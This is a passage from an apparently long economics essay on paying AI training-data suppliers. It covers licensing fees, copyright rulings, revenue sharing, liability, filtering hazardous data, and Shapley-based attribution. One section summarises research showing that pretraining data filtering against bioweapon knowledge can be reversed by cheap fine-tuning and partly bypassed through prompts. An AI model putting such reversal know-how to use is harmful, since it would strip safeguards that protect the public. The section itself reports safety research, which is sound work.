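The developer in this model has no hidden effort either, so it can absorb the difference between what its AI model earns and what the creators receive, which avoids Holmstrom's problem. The tariff isn't a revenue share, and a buyer that can verify effort doesn't need one. A buyer that can't verify effort can't pay a unit price for it.

### What each side could do without a deal

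A supplier's bargaining position can be weak when the developer can get data elsewhere. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a publisher that competes for users with an AI developer, and the developer can also buy data from experts. In one example, the whole audience is worth 1 to either firm and a full set of expert data costs 0.32. If the publisher shares nothing, the developer buys the full set, attracts every user and earns 0.68, while the publisher earns nothing. The publisher does better by giving the developer 68% of its data and *paying* it 0.1 per unit to take them. The developer then buys no expert data, and the publisher keeps 32% of the audience and earns about 0.25. The model takes the price as given rather than deriving it from bargaining, and the example assumes that expert data can fully replace the publisher's.

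For published work, the developer may also be able to use the data without permission. Under American copyright law, this depends on whether training is *fair use*, an exception that courts apply case by case. Suppose an archive would add $20 million to a developer's profit. If the developer uses it without a licence, the publisher will sue for $12 million and each side will spend $2 million on lawyers. If both think the publisher has a 50% chance of winning, the publisher expects to net $4 million from the lawsuit. A licence saves $4 million in legal costs, half of which goes to the publisher, so the fee is $6 million. Court rulings can change this fee even if the archive's curation stays the same. A ruling in another case that raised the publisher's chances to 75% would raise the fee to $9 million. If courts settled that the use was fair, the publisher would have no case and the fee would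 fall to zero.

American rulings so far are mixed. According to Dai and colleagues, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) held that training on books was fair use if Anthropic had bought them but not if it had downloaded them from pirate sites. Under that ruling, a developer can buy a copy instead of licensing the book, so an author could not expect much more than the cover price, far below the $2,500 per book in the HarperCollins deal. Piracy remains expensive. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that a $1.5 billion settlement in the case won approval in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a different judge found that Meta's training on pirated books was fair use, but said the plaintiffs might have won with better evidence.

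ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. It trained the system on about 25,000 memos from a contractor, LegalEase, whose writers had taken many of their questions from Westlaw's summaries of court opinions. In September 2026, in the first appeals court ruling on AI training, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use. Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, according to arguments described in Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, notes that ROSS could have written its own questions from ten million free court opinions, but copied the summaries because that was quicker. ROSS should therefore have paid no more for a licence than roughly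 the extra cost of writing its own questions.

The ROSS ruling may not help a novelist or a newspaper much against a chatbot company, because ROSS's system only retrieved existing text and ROSS meant it to replace the product whose summaries it had copied. Mills reads the decision more broadly, as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. If courts adopted that reading, every licence publishers signed would strengthen their position in the next negotiation. In Brinsa's narrower account, ROSS harmed Thomson Reuters by building a substitute for Westlaw. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, described the question as still unsettled in early November.

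These rulings affect curation only if the firms cannot use a fee. In the two-firm example, suppose a ruling forces another developer to offer $500,000 for data it had been taking from the supplier for free, which gives the supplier a disagreement payoff of 0.5. If the firms can bargain only over the share, it rises from 31% to about 40% and the supplier takes more care, but joint surplus falls to 2.00. If they can also set a fee, the share stays at 20% and the fee rises from 0.39 to 0.64. Likewise, better alternatives change the lump sums in Dai and colleagues' tariff but not the unit prices.

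Labelling firms have less at stake in these cases, because their answers don't exist until a developer orders them. Dai and colleagues make the related point that even if fair use let a developer take any published work, it could still pay in advance for work that nobody would otherwise produce. Publishers could then no longer charge for permission, but they could charge for what a web crawler can't collect, such as corrected files, unpublished material and records of where each item came from. A broad win for developers might therefore reduce publishers' total income but make a larger share of it depend on curation.

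## Whether shared revenue rewards safety

A revenue share rewards the supplier only for work that brings in revenue, no matter how the firms set the share. Some safety work does bring in revenue. If a chatbot invents a court ruling and a law firm cites it, the law firm suffers and may switch to a more reliable product, so a supplier that keeps invented rulings out of its training answers helps the developer keep a customer. But if a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have paid for the chatbot. Their losses are an externality, and preventing them may add nothing to revenue.

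### Filtering that protects outsiders

In the two-firm example, suppose the supplier can also filter hazardous text out of its data. Filtering *z* units costs the supplier *z*²/2 million dollars, adds 0.1*z* million to revenue and prevents *z* million in harm to outsiders.

The efficient level is *z* = 1.1, where the marginal cost of filtering equals the 0.1 that each unit adds to revenue plus the 1 it saves outsiders. A supplier with 20% of revenue earns only 0.02 per unit, so it stops at 0.02, less than 2% of the efficient level. A larger share can't solve this, because even with all the revenue the supplier would stop at 0.1, as would a company that owned both firms and ignored outsiders.

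Now suppose a law makes the developer compensate outsiders in full. The supplier still gets 20% of gross revenue (before any deductions), so it still filters 0.02. The developer wants much more filtering but can't observe or enforce it. It could offer the supplier a larger share, but the share that maximises the firms' joint profit only rises from about 20% to 22%, because the supplier's reward for filtering is weak.

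The firms do better if they share revenue net of damages, meaning the developer subtracts any damages from its revenue before calculating the supplier's 20%. Each unit of filtering is then worth 0.2 × (0.1 + 1) = 0.22 to the supplier, so it filters 0.22 units. The firms would also prefer to give the supplier a larger share, about 36%, because its work now saves them damages as well as bringing in revenue.

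| Arrangement | Safety filtering |
|---|---|
| Efficient level, counting outsiders | 1.1 |
| One company owns both firms and pays no damages | 0.1 |
| Supplier gets 20% of revenue, nobody pays damages | 0.02 |
| Supplier gets 20% of gross revenue, developer pays damages | 0.02 |
| Supplier gets 20% of revenue net of damages | 0.22 |
| Supplier gets 36% of revenue net of damages | 0.39 |

Net sharing weakens the developer's own precautions. A developer that pays all the damages has the full incentive to test its model for hazards, but one that gives the supplier a 36% net share bears only 64% of them. The 36% figure does not account for this effect, so the best share would be lower if the developer's testing prevented much of the harm. Net sharing also gives a small supplier little incentive to filter. With 1% of net revenue, it would filter only 0.011.

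### Harm that is too large or too late

Damages deter a firm only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose the harm comes from a rare accident that would cost outsiders $500 million, and each unit of filtering lowers the chance of it by 0.2 percentage points. The expected benefit to outsiders is still $1 million per unit. With a 20% net share, the supplier would owe $100 million after an accident. If it has only $10 million, it will pay that and go bankrupt. Each unit of filtering then saves it an expected $20,000 in damages instead of $200,000, so it filters 0.04 units instead of 0.22.

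Limited liability protects the supplier's owners from damages the company cannot pay, since shareholders can lose only what they invested. A large developer can pay far more than a labelling firm, but a pandemic could cost more than any company owns.

Delay has a similar effect. Someone might misuse a model many years after a supplier delivered its data, and some data defects stay hidden until something triggers them. If damages come ten years later and the supplier discounts future money at 10% a year, it values a dollar of those damages at 39 cents. Its filtering falls from 0.22 to about 0.10, even if the contract is still in force. If the contract ends after five years and doesn't cover later claims, filtering falls back to 0.02.

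### Who pays under current law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier to sue over defective AI. It applies to products that firms put on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. According to Inside Privacy, the directive covers AI and other software, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Victims can also recover for psychological harm.

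Several changes make it easier to claim for harm that is hard to trace or slow to appear. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists new presumptions that a product was defective or caused the damage, rights to see the other side's evidence, and longer time limits for latent damage. The limit rises from the usual ten years after the product reaches the market to 25 for personal injuries that are slow to appear. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but in June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third had published draft bills.

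Whether the directive covers data suppliers is less clear. Its definition of a product now includes software, digital manufacturing files and raw materials (Product Law Perspective, 2026), and makers of defective components can also be liable. A victim could argue that a dataset is a component of the model. But the directive's preamble says that mere information is not a product, and a set of legal answers looks much more like information than like a component. Most victims would probably sue the developer.

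The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, so someone who lost their savings by following a chatbot's advice could not claim under it. Victims of a biological attack would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect contributed to the attack, which could be very hard if the attacker had also used textbooks and search engines.

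American proposals also focus on developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of the largest models over serious harm. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue.

A supplier with a share of gross revenue could ignore nearly all of this. Reed Smith notes that companies can't use a contract to escape liability for defective software under the EU directive. However, a developer that has paid a victim may recover some of the money from its supplier if their contract allows it.

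### When safety competes with other work

In the cases considered so far, a revenue share has at worst done little for safety, because the supplier could filter hazardous text without neglecting its other work. If filtering and the other work need the same people, a revenue share can make safety worse.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their effort between several tasks. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may spend more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity or creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure. When one task pays more, workers give up more pay by spending time on the others.

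Suppose that the supplier's curation *x* and filtering *z* need the same overworked reviewers, so that doing more of one makes the other more expensive, and that their total cost is *x*²/2 + *z*²/2 + *xz*/2. Suppose also that each unit of either is worth 0.3 to the supplier because of professional pride and the hope of repeat orders. Under a flat fee, the supplier does 0.2 units of each. If it receives 20% of revenue, it does 0.45 units of curation but only 0.09 of filtering, and outsiders suffer about $107,000 more harm. At a share of 37.5%, it stops filtering altogether.

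Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to incentives. Their argument suggests that a flat fee may be safer than a revenue share for data whose hazards nobody can measure. But the argument depends on the tasks competing for the supplier's effort. If a lawyer who checks an answer for mistakes also notices dangerous advice in it, paying for accuracy will improve safety too.

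Another solution is for one firm to look for valuable text in return for a revenue share while another filters it for a flat fee. Developers that filter their own data already divide the work in a similar way, but they have little financial reason to prevent harm they won't have to pay for. For Beam, Reflection redacted personal data and filtered out not-safe-for-work material. *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs. Doing the work in that order fits the theory, but a tight schedule would explain it just as well.

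### What filtering does to a model

The assumption that filtering adds 0.1 to revenue was only for illustration. Experiments can't measure the true effect on revenue, but they show what a model loses when its developer filters the data, and therefore what customers might miss.

*Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strongest filter used only a keyword list and removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training. The paper then tested the models on questions about biology relevant to weapons, excluding those that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not appear to lower their overall scores on common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

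The filtering was cheap. A two-stage version took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour, and used under 1% of the computing needed for training. The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter's classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

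Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, but removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for one model in each pair. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. This removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but that advantage was already small. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Stricter filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology.

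Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's test score can be misleading. They compared several classifiers on test documents written by an AI model. When they added the top scorer as a second check on real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of the hazardous topics than one trained without any filter. A supplier could therefore use a filter with an excellent test score without reducing the model's hazardous knowledge.

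Later experiments suggest that filtering works better in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams and had no noticeable loss in other subjects. It modelled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When the filter removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects also widened with size, up to 5 billion parameters, while the gap on other subjects stayed small.

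The newest of these studies, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), is less reassuring. It tested removing viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 and hardly changed it for other proteins. But most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018. A filter can therefore look effective on average but barely reduce a model's accuracy on influenza, one of the viruses people worry about most.

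Anyone who can download a filtered model can undo the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by training on the removed proteins, which cost about $80 for the largest model. The *Deep Ignorance* models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on hazardous text, much more than models with other safeguards, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. The *Deep Ignorance* models could also use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could supply some of the information that the filter removed.

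In these experiments, filtering reduced hazardous knowledge and general scores held up, at least for models of modest size. But the experiments mostly tested knowledge, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work less well against narrow behaviours than against broad areas of knowledge. There is less reason to expect that a supplier could filter out, for example, a tendency to deceive.

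### What filtering does to revenue

If filtering leaves general scores about the same, most customers won't notice it, so a developer that wants to filter gives up few sales. But under a revenue-sharing contract, a supplier that filters carefully then earns about the same as one that doesn't, so the contract gives suppliers little financial reason to take that care.

Some customers will notice, however. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help one researcher create a vaccine and another person design a deadly pathogen. A filter that removes the subject makes the model less useful to both, which reduces revenue. If each unit of filtering lowers revenue by 0.1, a supplier paid 20% of gross revenue loses 0.02 per unit on top of its costs, so it won't filter at all. It might even seek out hazardous text to make the model more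 useful to biologists. If it were paid 20% of revenue net of damages instead, it would still filter 0.18 units.

A supplier's reward also depends on what other suppliers do. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep it from learning Spanish by filtering out the Spanish stories. Filtering became much less effective when it missed even a few of them. If hazardous text works the same way, one careless supplier can undo much of the benefit of careful filtering by nine others. Each of the nine then has less reason to take care, even if the contract makes it pay part of the damages.

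Roland and colleagues propose a technique that could make safety work more profitable. They add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and direct most of what the model learns about that subject into its module. A developer can then switch off a virology module for the public and leave it on for a vetted laboratory, without paying to train two models. In their tests, switching off a module was roughly as effective as filtering at removing knowledge.

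The technique requires someone to label the training text by subject. Accurate labels would help the developer keep the laboratory as a customer while protecting everyone else, so a revenue share would reward the supplier for labelling virology papers correctly instead of for leaving them in. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not used the technique in any of its production models and may never do so. Some hazardous knowledge may also be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate the two.

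### A safety rule that backfires

If shared revenue doesn't reward safety enough, a regulator could set a minimum standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a standard can make a product less safe when two firms share revenue and the standard applies only to the firm that moves second. The model extends the fine-tuning game from the previous section to safety. The supplier again moves first and the developer second. Each can add to the product's safety, and revenue rises with the final safety level.

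Suppose revenue is twice the final safety and the firms split it equally. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 1.0, revenue is 2, and each firm earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose a regulator requires the developer to sell a product with safety of at least 0.9, which the product already exceeds. The supplier can then do nothing and let the developer meet the standard alone. The developer would choose only 0.5 by itself, but the rule forces it up to 0.9. That costs it 0.81 and brings in 0.9 in revenue, so it still makes a profit of 0.09. The supplier gets 0.9 without spending anything, which is better than 0.75. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

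In this example, a standard that applies only to the developer backfires if it is set above 0.75 and below 1.0. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such standard exists whenever both firms get part of the revenue and costs rise with the square of effort. The danger is smaller when the supplier's share is smaller. If the supplier gets 20% of the revenue, only standards between 0.9 and 1.0 backfire, and if it gets 1%, only those between 0.995 and 1.0 do. For a typical data supplier, the effect would be too small to matter.

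A safety rule that binds both firms can help everyone. If the supplier must deliver safety of at least 0.6 and the developer must raise it to at least 1.2, each adds 0.6 and earns 0.84, compared with 0.75 without regulation. Without the rule, both firms would like to promise this extra effort, but each would have a reason to break the promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms call for regulation of their own industry.

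A minimum standard for data suppliers would be hard to enforce, however, because regulators can't easily see how well a supplier has filtered its data.

More importantly, safety earns revenue in their model. The rule backfires because the firms were already providing safety for profit, and the supplier could leave that work to the developer. If safety benefited only outsiders, neither firm would provide any without regulation, so a standard for the developer could not reduce safety. The developer would have to meet the standard alone or withdraw the product.

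### Reputation and corporate customers

A defender of revenue sharing could reply that safety increases revenue more than the example assumes. A disaster would damage a developer's reputation and drive away even customers it didn't harm. Banks, hospitals and other large customers also have staff who can examine a model before they buy it. These buyers may avoid a developer with a bad record, partly because they don't want to justify that choice to their own customers or regulators.

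Losing revenue when outsiders are harmed could lead suppliers to filter much more. If each dollar of harm reduced the developer's revenue by a dollar, a supplier with 20% of gross revenue would filter 0.22 units, as much as under net sharing, even without a lawsuit. But for that supplier to filter the efficient amount, 1.1 units, each unit would have to bring in $5.5 million of revenue, over five times the harm it prevents. For a supplier with 1% of revenue, each unit would have to bring in $110 million.

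Reputation also works only if customers can tell good products from bad ones. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) argue in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that buyers struggle to judge AI products, partly because they can't predict how often a system will produce false information, and that this lets firms compete less hard on quality. They cite DoNotPay, a company that falsely advertised its product as a robot lawyer that could replace human expertise. If buyers can misjudge a product that gives them bad advice, they will find it even harder to judge the risk that a product will help a stranger commit a rare crime.

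Restaurants in Los Angeles became much cleaner when they had to display their hygiene grades, and developers could likewise publish their models' scores on tests of hazardous knowledge. But diners avoid badly graded restaurants to protect their own health, while a company that pays more for a model that scores low on bioweapons knowledge is mostly protecting other people, and some of its competitors will buy the cheaper model.

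## Paying for measured data quality

Revenue depends on much besides the data, and it mostly doesn't reflect harm to third parties. A developer can tie payment more closely to the supplier's work by testing the data, or a model trained on them, and paying according to the result. A test can also measure things that customers never notice. This works only if the result improves when the supplier takes more care, and if the supplier has no cheaper way to improve it.

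### Test scores

Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, study a buyer that pays in proportion to a model's accuracy on a held-out test, meaning questions that nobody used in training. The supplier privately chooses how many examples, *n*, to collect. Average accuracy is then

1 − *θ* − *d*/*n*^*p*,

where *θ* is the error that no amount of data would remove, *d* reflects the complexity of the training method, and *p* measures how quickly more data help.

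Suppose perfect accuracy would be worth $10 million to the developer, *θ* is 0.1, *d* is 100, *p* is 1, and each example costs the supplier $10. A developer that could observe *n* would pay for 10,000 examples, because another one would add only about the $10 it costs. Accuracy would be 89%, and the developer would have $8.8 million left after paying $100,000 for the data. Economists call this ideal outcome the *first-best*.

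A developer that can't observe *n* can offer the supplier 25% of the value of the accuracy measured on the test. The supplier will then pay $10 for another example only if it adds at least $40 of value. The value of an extra example is inversely proportional to the square of *n*, so the supplier stops at 5,000 examples, half the first-best amount. Accuracy is 88%, worth $8.8 million. The supplier receives $2.2 million and the developer keeps $6.6 million, 75% of its first-best payoff.

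The two fractions don't depend on the numbers chosen. When *p* is 1, halving the data always loses as much value as the first-best data cost, so the developer keeps three quarters of its first-best payoff. The payment only has to cover the supplier's costs. For other values of *p*, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues derive a different rate, and the developer always gets at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, of its first-best payoff.

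The supplier in this example earns $2.15 million for $50,000 of work. A rate of 3% would leave the developer with about $8.2 million, but the developer could find that rate only if it knew how hard the task was and what the examples cost. It can set the 25% rate without knowing either, provided that *θ* and the cost per example are low enough. This matters because the supplier often knows more about the task than the developer does, so the supplier can do little work and blame a mediocre score on the task's difficulty.

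The guarantee holds even if the test has only one question. The developer would pay $2.5 million for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and a supplier that cares only about its average income would still collect 5,000 examples. A labelling firm that has to pay its staff is unlikely to accept a 12% chance of earning nothing, so a real test would need many questions.

The score has to be verifiable, and publishing it is not enough. The supplier must not see the test questions before it delivers, or it could include the answers in its data. The contract should also fix how the developer trains the test model, since the developer could otherwise pay less by training the model badly. The test model also has to learn mainly from this supplier's data. If it learns from ten suppliers' data, each supplier's influence on the score is as diluted as its influence on revenue.

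### A bonus for passing

In *Delegated Classification* (2023), Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld consider a hospital that buys a model from a provider and worries that the provider labelled only some of the training data. The hospital has a limited budget, so it wants to keep the largest sum it might have to pay as small as possible. If the provider chooses between two levels of effort, the best contract pays a bonus when the test result is more likely under high effort than under low effort, and nothing otherwise. The smallest bonus that works is

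(extra cost of high effort) ÷ (total variation distance).

The distance is how much high effort raises the provider's probability of earning the bonus. It is 1 if the test always reveals the provider's effort and 0 if the test result doesn't depend on effort.

The formula also applies to the supplier that promised to have two lawyers check each of 1,000 answers. The second check costs $200,000 and reduces the error rate from 10% to 4%. The developer reviews a random sample at $200 per answer. If it finds few enough errors, it pays the bonus on top of the basic fee.

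| Answers reviewed | Errors allowed | Chance of bonus with two checks | Chance with one check | Smallest bonus | Average bonus paid | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 86% | 25% | $328,000 | $282,000 | $10,000 |
| 200 | 13 | 97% | 6% | $219,000 | $212,000 | $40,000 |

Whether the developer reviews 50 answers or 200, doing the second check raises the supplier's expected bonus by $200,000, exactly what the check costs. Reviewing 200 costs $30,000 more but lowers the expected bonus by $70,000, so it saves the developer $40,000 overall. The developer would have less reason to pay for the larger sample if it could cut the basic fee by the amount a careless supplier expects to collect by luck.

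The standard must be realistic. If the developer allowed no errors in a sample of 50, a second check would raise the chance of the bonus only from 0.5% to 13%. With a bonus of $328,000, the check would be worth about $41,000 to the supplier, who would skip it. Saig and colleagues found the same effect in simulations based on real records of how accuracy grows with data. When the buyer slightly overestimated what the provider could achieve, the provider collected the smallest dataset possible. Underestimates did much less damage.

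A court would have to accept the error count, and the developer's lawyer has a reason to find more errors. The supplier and the developer might therefore both prefer a neutral reviewer and a written definition of an error.

A developer can use either kind of payment to reward safety if it has a test for it. For example, a contract could pay more when a model trained on the supplier's data scores near chance on questions about biological weapons. The supplier would then earn money for filtering that adds nothing to revenue, which no revenue share can offer. But the supplier would care only about hazards that the test covers, and a small sample would miss faults that are rare or appear only after a particular trigger. Like a revenue share, a contract that tested only capability could draw reviewers away from filtering.

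### Checks on individual annotators

Some labels can't be checked against a correct answer. In preference labelling, an annotator reads two chatbot answers and chooses the better one, and the developer trains its model to produce the kind of answer that annotators choose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine how a company can tell whether an annotator is paying attention in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They argue that the finished model's performance is almost useless for this, because it reflects the work of many annotators as well as data from other sources.

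In their model, an annotator considers a fraction *η* of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. An expert can check the work by labeling some of the same pairs. Suppose that 70% of careful people, experts included, would prefer the first answer in each pair. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, because two careful people often differ. An annotator who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. It would take about 10,000 checks to tell these two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error each way.

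Real datasets include clearer choices, which make checking easier. Liu and colleagues calculated the fewest checks any method would need, even one that knew how a careful population would divide on every pair. Three of the four datasets required roughly 100 to 500 checks per annotator to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The fourth, where most choices were clear, required far fewer. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a company that can afford several hundred expert checks a week might as well hire the experts to label the pairs.

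One proposal is to show annotators some of the same pairs twice. If careful annotators contradict themselves on 1% of repeats, an annotator who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs will contradict themselves on about 11%. With 50 repeated pairs, a company could pass annotators who have at most two contradictions. About 99% of careful annotators would pass, compared with about 8% of those who flip coins. The company would need an accurate record of both choices, but no expert.

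However, the calculation assumes that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer, or asks a chatbot that gives stable replies, would pass with little effort. Repeats also don't measure whether the annotator's judgement is good. An annotator who consistently prefers friendly but dangerous medical advice would get a perfect score, so this method can't measure safety. The company would still need experts to check at least the dangerous cases.

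The company can pay annotators for consistency with a bonus above some threshold or with a payment that rises steadily with consistency. If annotators are risk-averse and can adjust their care by small degrees, the rising payment is better when the company checks many labels. If *n* is now the number of checks, the shortfall from the first-best shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under the rising payment and 1/√(*n* log *n*) under the bonus. Checking four times as many labels therefore removes three quarters of the shortfall under the rising payment, compared with a little over half under the bonus. Saig and colleagues favour a bonus because their buyer wants to limit its largest payment, whereas Liu and colleagues' buyer has to compensate annotators for uncertain pay.

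Under a revenue share, a labelling firm's hourly contractors still have no stake in the result. Paying annotators directly also solves this problem.

### Estimating each supplier's contribution

When a model is trained on many suppliers' data, the developer could try to pay each supplier for what its data added. The best-known rule for this is the *Shapley value*. A supplier's Shapley value is the average amount its dataset adds when the suppliers' datasets are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

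Suppose supplier A's data alone would bring in $6 million and supplier B's $4 million, but the datasets overlap and together bring in only $8 million. A's data add $6 million if they are added first and $4 million if they are added second, so A's Shapley value is the average, $5 million. B's data add $4 million or $2 million, so B's value is $3 million. The two values total $8 million, and the suppliers split the $2 million overlap equally, each receiving $1 million less than its data would bring in alone.

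In practice, the developer would pay each supplier a percentage of its Shapley value. If A improves its data in a way that adds $1 million whether or not B's data are present, A's Shapley value rises by the full $1 million. A supplier paid 20% of its Shapley value therefore gets 20 cents of each dollar it adds this way, however many other suppliers there are, whereas under an equal split its share would shrink as more suppliers joined. But if A adds material that B already supplies, A's Shapley value still rises by $500,000 and B's falls by the same amount, even though the joint total hasn't changed.

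### What attribution can measure in large models

Calculating exact Shapley values requires training a model on every combination of suppliers' data. Ten suppliers give 1,024 combinations and thirty give over a billion. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes the repeated training as infeasible even for models of moderate size. Developers can sample some of the combinations or use small stand-in models, but then they are basing payments on estimates.

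*Influence functions* estimate how a model would differ if a training example had been missing, without retraining it. They use the finished model's gradients, which show how small changes to its internal numbers would change its errors. The exact calculation is still impractical for large language models, but *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that an approximation called LoRIF can handle models with 70 billion parameters. Attribution is therefore possible at that scale, but it may not be accurate enough to determine payments.

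Recent evidence suggests that data attribution isn't yet reliable enough to base payments on. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on the pretraining of language models. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property the researchers were trying to trace. The results also varied with model size, the behaviour studied and the approximation used. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant and distracting data made attribution worse, and web data contain plenty of both.

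Even a method with a good accuracy score may not be accurate enough to set payments. Researchers often use the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) defines. They train models on random subsets of the data and add up the estimated contributions of the examples in each subset. The score measures how closely the ranking of these sums matches the ranking of the models' actual outputs. Adding contributions ignores overlap like that between A and B, and a correct ranking can still get the amounts wrong. *Follow the Gradient* likewise uses its scores only to rank documents, which is enough to decide which ones to remove but not how much to pay for them.

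These methods also cannot attribute revenue directly. They need a measure of behaviour that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, such as its error on a fixed set of test questions (*Concept Influence*, 2026). The firms would have to agree on such a measure as a substitute for revenue. To verify the result, the supplier would need access to the model's internal workings, or a neutral party with that access.

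A contract can reward safety if the test measures it, for instance through the model's error on prompts that it should refuse. *Follow the Gradient* traces declines in safety back to training data, so a developer might use similar scores to fine suppliers for harmful documents. Filtering is harder to reward because attribution divides credit among the documents in the training set, so a document that the supplier removed gets none. The developer would need the unfiltered data to measure the filter's effect.

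### Shapley royalties, and how to game them

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes a Shapley Royalty Share for copyright owners. For each picture an AI system generates, the scheme would compare models trained on different owners' work and pay most to those whose work made the picture more likely. Because this rewards influence on the output, an owner with careless captions or unlicensed images could still earn a large royalty.

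*Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets* (Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury, 2026) describes a further problem for marketplaces that sell data to many buyers. If two suppliers have equally good, interchangeable datasets, the marketplace may earn as much by using one as by using both, and the supplier left out gets nothing for its work. The paper proposes guaranteeing each supplier a minimum payment. It proves that finding the most profitable way to do this is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, though it gives a fast approximation for some markets. It also says that underpaid sellers invest less in curation, but cites only a news article for this.

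Suppliers can also raise their payment by presenting the same data differently. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which two suppliers, A and B, hold data worth 1 when combined and nothing separately. Each supplier has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A splits its data between two false names and the model needs all three parts, each part has a Shapley value of 1/3, so A collects 2/3.

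A supplier can also increase its share by copying its data. Suppose A and B have identical datasets, and either one alone provides the full value of 1. Each again gets 1/2, but A can submit its data twice under different names and collect 2/3. This rewards a supplier for adding the duplicates that careful curation removes.

Two other rules resist attempts to raise payments by copying data, according to *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020). The *Banzhaf value* averages what a dataset adds to every combination of the others, counting each combination equally. The *leave-one-out value* is what the model would lose without that dataset. The table shows A's total payment under each rule in the two examples.

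| A's behaviour | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical data, honest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Identical data, A submits a copy | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both datasets needed, honest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both datasets needed, A splits its data | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2 |

Leave-one-out is a poor basis for pay. It pays nothing to two honest suppliers that happen to have the same data, and it doubles A's payment if A splits. The Banzhaf value does well in these examples, but its payments don't generally add up to the revenue available. A contract would therefore have to rescale them, and Burnat and Davidson warn that rescaling can change whether splitting pays.

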